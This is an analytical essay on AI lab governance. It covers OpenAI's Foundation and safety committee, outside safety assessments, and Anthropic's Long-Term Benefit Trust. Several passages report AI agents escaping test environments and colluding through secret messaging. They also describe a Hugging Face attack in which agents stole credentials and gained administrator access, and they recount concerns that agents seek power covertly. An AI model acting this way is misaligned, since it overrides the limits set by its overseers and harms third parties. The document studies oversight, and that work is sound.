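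In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan that October. Her office represents the people a charity exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, prompted OpenAI to change the plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it.

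Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. Microsoft got 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* (2025), and employees and other investors hold the rest. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits, so the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above it in return for shares it could use much sooner.

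The Foundation's shares in OpenAI were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. The Foundation's grants depend largely on the value of these shares, so a safety decision that makes OpenAI less valuable also makes the charity poorer.

The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, so its control does not depend on the size of its financial stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds these shares. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not call that power "sole", so other shareholders may be able to remove a director for cause. The company needs the Foundation's written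 approval to change its mission, sell control of itself or, except in some acquisitions, issue new shares with the right to vote on directors.

The most important condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Normally, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit.

Suppose a new model would earn $2 billion in its first three months, and the safety team wants to spend those three months on further tests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could lawfully decide either way after weighing the revenue against the tests. OpenAI's directors must ignore what shareholders would gain from an early release. A director could still argue that the $2 billion serves the mission by paying for research, so the rule is less strict than it looks.

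It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI has never said publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue. In 2023 the directors dismissed Altman mainly over his candour. If a future board dismissed a chief executive for the same reason, shareholders could argue that this was an ordinary management decision and that the directors had to weigh the financial cost.

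Bonta can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing. The Foundation must notify him at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights. He can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but he cannot veto it, so he would have to sue or threaten to sue to stop it.

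Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must also be available to meet with Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The memorandum does not require the Safety and Security Committee to meet with his office, so Bonta may hear about safety mostly from the company.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

These conditions only work if the Foundation's directors are willing to overrule the company's, and most of them are the same people. In autumn 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, and nine also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the restructuring. Altman is one of those nine. If all 11 vote, it takes six votes to remove a company director. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, would need four more votes from that director's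 colleagues on the company's board.

The nonprofit also relies on the company for legal help. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and the company's chief compliance officer gives that training together with outside lawyers.

When the attorneys general announced the deal, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is an obvious counterexample, but it lasted only five days.

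There is a reasonable case for the overlap. Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board hear about new models, contracts and incidents as they come up, while a completely separate board might know as little as the 2023 board did. Directors on both boards must also follow the mission-only rule when they make safety decisions for the company. But a director who approved a risky release on the company's board is poorly placed to criticise it later on the Foundation's board.

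Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, appointed to both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, is chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI partner. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all personally held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the memorandum. Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion.

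The California memorandum requires most of OpenAI's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The board decides who meets that test. Altman, the chief executive, is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company can plausibly claim to comply. But a director who wants a good deal from OpenAI as a customer, or who has invested in one of its suppliers, has reasons to stay on good terms with him.

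### What the committee sees and what it can stop

OpenAI's own employees are the first to check a new model. Under the Preparedness Framework, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group reports to OpenAI's leaders and to the Safety and Security Committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

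The committee receives regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on how OpenAI monitors models after release. It also meets representatives of the safety and security teams. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes these arrangements, which date from September 2024. The committee reviewed the assessment of the o1 model that month.

Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees but cannot vote. He is entitled to everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any additional safety and security information they get. If executives withhold something from the directors, he will not learn of it through these rights.

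The committee can require changes before a release or stop the release, even if the model has passed every threshold in OpenAI's own policy. The California memorandum also required the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over company actions related to safety and security. The attorney general receives a copy of the contract, but *Not For Private Gain* says OpenAI has revealed nothing about it.

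Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell what powers the committee has before a release. The agreements give it oversight of how OpenAI develops and deploys models, but the only power to stop something that they spell out is over releases. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal tests. If the committee's approval right covers tests and training runs, it could have insisted on better monitoring beforehand. Otherwise, it could do little until a model was ready for customers.

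The Safety Advisory Group's position is less secure than the committee's because it depends on a policy that OpenAI can rewrite. In May 2026 the company published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the new policy. But according to Not For Private Gain, the framework doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group the responsibilities it has under the older policy. The framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. For models still inside the company, it covers only some cases in which a model gets around oversight.

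The Foundation's board can reduce the Safety and Security Committee's authority. It has to give the California attorney general advance notice of any material change but does not need his consent. A majority of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company the committee oversees.

#### Part-time directors and staff

O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, described a committee of four, including Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. All four were directors with other jobs or commitments. Altman was also a member until he stepped down in 2024, which observers saw as making the committee more independent.

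Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Almost a year later, Calvin and his co-authors at Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any staff. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had still not appointed a chief executive.

The company must lend the Foundation staff and give it access to models and research, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this to borrow engineers, but they would then return to work for the executives whose decisions they had examined. An analyst who reported only to Kolter would be better placed to tell him that the company's own assessment was wrong.

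At the Musk trial, Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so he may only have meant that the company does the research. Still, his description differed from the arrangement the attorneys general had insisted on, in which a nonprofit committee has the final say on safety.

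### How the committee has used its powers

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he said under oath at the Musk trial that the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice and had held up other models by asking for more information before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

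This is the best evidence that the committee is more than a formality. Not For Private Gain, which is otherwise critical, calls it encouraging but reports finding no details of when or why the committee had used these powers. A two-day delay to finish paperwork and a two-month delay over a dangerous capability would both count as using them. If executives didn't push back, they may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that caused the company little trouble.

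The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was a harder test of the committee. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack.

On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. OpenAI released it within days. Сизов (2026) noted in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report, that the committee has the final say on releases, so it presumably allowed Astra's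 release.

That decision may have been right, because OpenAI had added safeguards, including isolated test environments and more monitoring. But the company had promised to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework dated from April 2025, did not list safeguards for a model at that level and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. The committee therefore had no agreed standard to hold the executives to.

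OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company also paused training for two weeks in August, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. These pauses are weaker evidence of the committee's oversight, since executives and staff can stop a run without it.

Under procedures that OpenAI announced in August, automated monitors must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). No committee of part-time directors could react that quickly, but one could check afterwards how often the alarm sounded and whether anybody ignored it.

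The committee could also review the plans before training begins. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says the company should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. OpenAI aspires to turn this documentation into a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If the committee had to approve these documents, it would have a say well before a release.

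### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee on September 9, 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. According to the Foundation, he attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

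Christiano joined OpenAI's board because he thinks the danger from AI is close. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He stressed that these were subjective estimates and did not come from a precise model.

Christiano expects AI to take over AI research within several months to several years. Better models would then produce better research, which would produce still better models. In six months, this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since 2017, when researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this risk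 is no longer just theoretical.

Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He did not want anyone to read his appointment as an endorsement, and asked the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The request is sensible because the committee's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether he wins any arguments there.

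Christiano's appointment also helped OpenAI meet a deadline. Delaware gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to have at least two directors who sat only on the Foundation's board, and until September Kolter was the only one. California's version calls for "at least one current" nonprofit director besides Kolter to serve only on that board, which, read strictly, could mean someone already on it in 2025. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, though it suggests that OpenAI used it for publicity after the Hugging Face attack.

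The suspicion that OpenAI appointed Christiano for good publicity may be partly right, but a company that wanted only publicity could have found a director less likely to embarrass it. Christiano can judge technical evidence for himself, which few directors can do. If the committee's other members stayed on, his appointment brought it to five members, and the three who also sat on the company's board could outvote him and Kolter.

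He remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the Foundation said he would recuse himself there from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses some of his help.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

A committee that relies on the company's own reports can miss the same problems the company does. OpenAI has therefore let outsiders examine some of its records, most notably after the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, published an independent investigation on August 26, 2026, the same day OpenAI released its own technical report.

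Not For Private Gain drew on both reports. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 AI agents separate, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that the tools it uses to monitor models' written reasoning were not running during these tests.

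METR and Redwood, neither of which was responsible for the failure, investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. They had access to company records that the public and most of OpenAI's customers could not examine, and no outsider could have investigated in any depth without those records.

But OpenAI invited them after the attack had become public, when refusing would have looked bad. The inquiry concerned one incident that outsiders already knew about in outline. It may also have harmed one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, who says his managers blamed how he had communicated with METR.

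### Altman's promise and the November pilot

On September 12, 2026, Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with "employee-like access" to its systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors on September 22, which would give it time to fix problems before anyone disclosed the problems publicly.

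On November 16 the company announced a pilot with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
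| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of what this access involves. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices, use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests and many past transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce wrote that this was not comparable to "employee-like" access.

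NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

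OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI has good reasons to start carefully, since it has trade secrets to protect and employees might write less freely on Slack if outsiders were reading. But these problems were just as obvious in September, when Altman made the promise.

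OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord of September 29 and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought the pilot plausibly satisfied the accord, but worried that OpenAI was replacing Altman's stronger pledge with the accord's weaker commitments. He hoped the pilot would be a first step. Transluce, at least, has agreed with OpenAI that they intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

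#### Talking to employees

For employees with concerns, the most worrying rules are those on conversations with Apollo. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

An engineer might believe that OpenAI left its most alarming test results out of the material it gave Apollo. If the engineer is not on the approved list, OpenAI will probably learn who contacted Apollo, so doing so has little advantage over complaining to a manager. Von Arx said employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing", and an assessor who sees only what the company selected can easily miss the same things the company did.

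OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

#### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls its own report, although OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers if such removals affected their conclusions.

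Transluce has also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access directly to the committee. The findings will give Kolter and Christiano evidence that does not depend on what the chief executive tells them, which the directors of 2023 lacked. They would still have to persuade the rest of the committee to act on it.

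### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI's stock market listing, planned for 2027 or sooner, would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation would still hold the Class N shares. Its board could give them up, but the California attorney general would get at least 21 days' notice of any change of control. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

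A listing would also let more shareholders sue over the directors' balancing duty, because the threshold would fall from 2% of the shares to $2 million worth. An investor could sue over a costly delay, though the mission-only rule would be a strong defence if the delay was about safety. An advocacy group that bought $2 million of shares could also sue if it believed the directors had neglected the public benefit.

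Directors of a listed OpenAI would also feel financial pressure more quickly. A private company's value changes mainly when it raises money or employees sell shares. If the committee stopped a release at a listed company, the share price could fall within minutes. Employees, investors and the Foundation would see how much the decision had cost them, but not the harm it might have prevented.

But OpenAI would also have to tell investors much more about how it governs itself, including its dealings with companies its directors have a stake in. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business interests before the listing, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

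## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The OpenAI Foundation loses money when a safety decision makes OpenAI less valuable. In 2023, Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors but, unlike the Foundation, have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted trustees independent enough to balance the public's interests against those of stockholders.

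### How the trustees elect directors

The trust holds Class T shares, which have no economic value and carry no vote on ordinary shareholder business but let the trustees elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Each step depended on time passing or on Anthropic reaching milestones, such as raising more money. Anthropic promised the trustees a majority within four years regardless. The board now has seven seats, and the trustees fill four.

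The trustees appointed Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, to Anthropic's board in 2024, Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, in February 2026. In April Anthropic announced that they had also appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, which gave the trustees' appointees a majority for the first time, with four of seven seats.

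The majority lasted only a few weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presumes that he had a conflict of interest. The trustees had still not replaced him in late October, when the board looked like this:

| Director | Who elected the seat before the listing | Who elects it now |
|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings | Trustees | Trustees |
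| Chris Liddell | Trustees | Trustees |
| Vas Narasimhan | Trustees | Trustees |
| Vacant since May 2026 | Trustees | Trustees |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common shareholders | Founders, through their voting majority |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair | Common shareholders | Founders, through their voting majority |
| Yasmin Razavi, of the investment firm Spark Capital | Preferred shareholders, mostly outside investors | Founders, through their voting majority |

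The trustees therefore had the right to elect a majority but had elected only three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter that applied before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the three trust-elected directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it, Dario Amodei would have decided. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion would have failed anyway. The three could not have held a board meeting by themselves, since a quorum on a seven-seat board is normally four. The trustees could have fixed these problems by electing a fourth director to the empty seat.

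### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. It has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the public's Class A shares carry one vote each. Business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes. The trustees hold Class T, employees hold Class E, and the seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

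Suppose shareholders cast 1,000 votes on a general matter. The founders hold 501 and everyone else holds 499. If four of the seven founders agree, they decide the result. If the founders can't form a majority, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). So if the public voted 300 to 199 in favour, the founders' 501 votes would split roughly 301 to 200, and the public would in effect decide. Anthropic can sell more shares without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the vote.

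The founders can use these votes to fill three board seats, including the one that investors used to control, but not the trustees' four. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, the trustees must treat one of their four directors as "designated". If they want to appoint that director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

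This makes the trustees' majority much less secure. Suppose the trustees fill the empty seat and then conclude that Dario Amodei should go. Three of their directors agree, but the designated director sides with the founders' three, so the motion fails by four votes to three. The trustees try to replace the designated director, the nominating committee refuses, and the decision goes to a staff vote. If the staff prefer Amodei, he stays. The co-founders hold no Class E shares, so they can't vote, but they have hired and led the people who can.

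In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trustees to take over only once enough founders have left.

The S-1 also gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and advise the company's leaders. The pre-listing charter entitled them to advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or selling a majority of the shares. loops thinks the notice was meant to give the trustees time to act through their directors. It is of little use for that purpose if their directors are one short of a majority.

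### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats. Its chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine, another trustee, heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. The astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

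Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen new ones for one-year terms, "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when Fontaine joined. Trustees cannot have a financial stake in the company.

None of the four trustees is a specialist in AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, who is such a specialist, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024 for a government job. He now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Bernanke knows how to run an institution during a crisis, and Stubbs can read a technical report critically. But if Anthropic's researchers wrongly told them that a model was safe, they would have more trouble finding the mistake than Christiano would.

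Cuéllar's move also shows that a trustee without shares can still have something to gain from the company. There is no sign that he was lenient with Anthropic while he was a trustee. But other trustees may now reasonably wonder whether their own service could lead to a senior job, and a ban on hiring trustees for a few years after they leave would remove the temptation.

### The case for the trust and the case against it

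The strongest argument for the trust is that its trustees don't profit when Anthropic does, so they can pick a director who is likely to delay a valuable product without giving up any money.

Who chooses a company's directors matters most when the sums are large. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter, which was so high that the directors could not properly have refused it, even if they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could refuse such an offer, but doing so would take courage, and directors who owe their seats to investors may not have it.

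The gradual transfer of power was also sensible, because nobody had tried this arrangement at a company like Anthropic and the founders could see how the first trustees performed before giving them more seats. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend it to others.

The same caution led Anthropic to write the provisions that critics dislike most. These "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic argued that a new institution might have flaws that would need correcting, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trustees gained power. It didn't say how large the supermajority was.

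*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, raises the concern that the trust might be too easy to overturn to have real power. A 90% threshold for overturning it would be very hard to reach, but a much lower one might let a few big investors and the founders do it together. Without accusing Anthropic of sabotage, the post argues that a body meant to resist people with billions of dollars at stake is hard to design, and that even well-meaning lawyers could write an agreement that leaves it weak.

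loops later found nothing in the September 2026 version of the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trustees. Converting the trustees' Class T stock into ordinary shares required their consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops therefore presumed that any way to dissolve the trust was in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have required the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways.

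On October 22, days before the S-1, the Wall Street Journal was still reporting that the trust, by then more than three years old, operated under undisclosed terms. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) carries the article in German. The S-1 disclosed some of those terms, including how the employee vote works. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the new structure is hard to change without broad agreement among the groups involved. This protects the trustees more from an impatient investor than from the founders, who are one of those groups.

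Trustees also depend on Anthropic for most of what they know about the company. Its safety policy, discussed below, has provided for sharing decisions about risky models with them, so they are better informed than OpenAI's directors were when ChatGPT came out. But Anthropic's staff write the reports on those decisions. Critics have proposed that the trust employ a technical expert who holds no Anthropic equity and whom Anthropic cannot dismiss. The expert could help the trustees check the reports.

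It is also unclear whether the directors chosen by the trustees would get to review a dangerous model before its release. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen any explicit rule requiring management to let the board decide whether to release such a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has weaknesses, but it has written authority to stop a release. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could be seen as protecting the mission or as compromising the trustees' independence.

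The trustees are not known to have opposed Anthropic's management on anything important. They may have changed management's mind in private, or had no reason to object. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Until then, outsiders can judge the trustees mainly by their appointees, most of whom are experienced executives of large companies.

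### Reporting a breach, and leaving on good terms

An Anthropic employee with a safety concern normally starts inside the company rather than with the trustees. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its written rules for testing models and adding safeguards as the models become more dangerous. In the October 2024 version, the company promised staff protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Complaints about the officer can go to one or more board members.

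That is a reasonable design for a narrow purpose. In October 2024, however, Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders who now share the voting majority. An employee who believed that the founders as a group were bending the policy would have had to tell one of them, or show that Kaplan was at fault in order to reach a director, who might have been Dario or Daniela Amodei. A right to go straight to a trust-elected director, or to the trustees, would help with the complaints that the founders are least suited to judge.

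Anthropic also had a problem with exit agreements, though a smaller one than OpenAI's. In July 2024, weeks after OpenAI's terms became public, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had by default put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied these terms to vested equity. A departing employee who refused to sign might therefore lose severance pay but not shares already earned.

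McCandlish said that the non-disparagement terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them since June. He said anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the old terms against people raising safety concerns. Anthropic then promised in its October 2024 policy that any non-disparagement clause it still uses won't stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

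The promise covers only safety concerns. Most of the complaints against Altman were about his candour or management, and a former Anthropic executive with an old agreement and a similar complaint might not know whether the promise covered it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic and said both were preoccupied with beating each other. He had worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In *Anthropic researcher resigns*, Nolan (2026) quotes him accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

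His main fear was that AI would soon improve itself without much human help. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes him predicting "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. The equity would therefore have vested at about the time Anthropic went public. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answers a common suspicion that AI researchers talk about superhuman machines to make their employers look valuable. Unlike Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, Coxon gave up only equity he had not yet earned.

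Coxon resigned publicly, and he is not known to have taken his complaint to the board or the trustees first. Anthropic's internal reporting route would not have suited the complaint, because it is for breaches of the company's safety policy and he was objecting to the company's whole strategy. Anthropic could follow that policy perfectly and still race OpenAI to build self-improving AI. The trustees would have been a more natural audience, because they appoint the directors who approve the strategy, but Anthropic's published rules give employees no right to bring them such a complaint.

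According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment research echoed Coxon's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for giving such powerful systems human values. The admission supports Coxon's account of the problem but doesn't settle whether Anthropic is reckless to carry on. Anthropic's founders have long argued that if someone is going to build dangerous AI, it is better for careful people to be among the leaders.

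Dario Amodei responded to fears of a race with *Pacing the Frontier*, an essay on the speed of AI development. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and by September 12, four days after Coxon's post, Altman had made a matching promise for OpenAI. This is the only part of the plan that Anthropic will carry out alone, and Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that it would adopt the rest only if the whole industry did.

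There is a good argument for that condition. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI and others might overtake it, and it would have less influence over what happened next. But Coxon had complained about this reasoning, which lets every company keep racing while it waits for the others to stop. Seven weeks after Coxon resigned over the prospect of recursive self-improvement, Anthropic was presenting it to investors as a necessity. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

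The evaluators could still help the trustees in particular by reporting their findings directly to the trust. The trustees would then no longer have to rely on Anthropic's managers to learn how a training run had gone. If the evaluators reported only to management, the trustees might learn of a problem at the same time as the public, or not at all.

### Would the trust have done better in 2023?

Suppose OpenAI had used Anthropic's current structure in November 2023, and its trustees and outside directors had come to distrust Altman for the same reasons its actual board did.

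The trustees would have started with a clear advantage, because Altman had a vote on new directors, while Anthropic's chief executive has no vote on who fills the trustees' seats, apart from whatever influence he has over the designated one. They would also have kept their seats through the crisis. If Anthropic's outside directors resigned under pressure, as most of OpenAI's did, the trustees could appoint others who shared their doubts.

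But the employees would still have had the decisive role. At Anthropic, a chief executive with as much staff support as Altman had would probably win the vote over the designated director, without anyone threatening to quit. A formal vote might be better than a revolt because the staff could hear the evidence before choosing. It might also come before any dismissal, when compromise was still possible. However, the trustees could win the vote only by revealing their plan, which OpenAI's directors were afraid to do.

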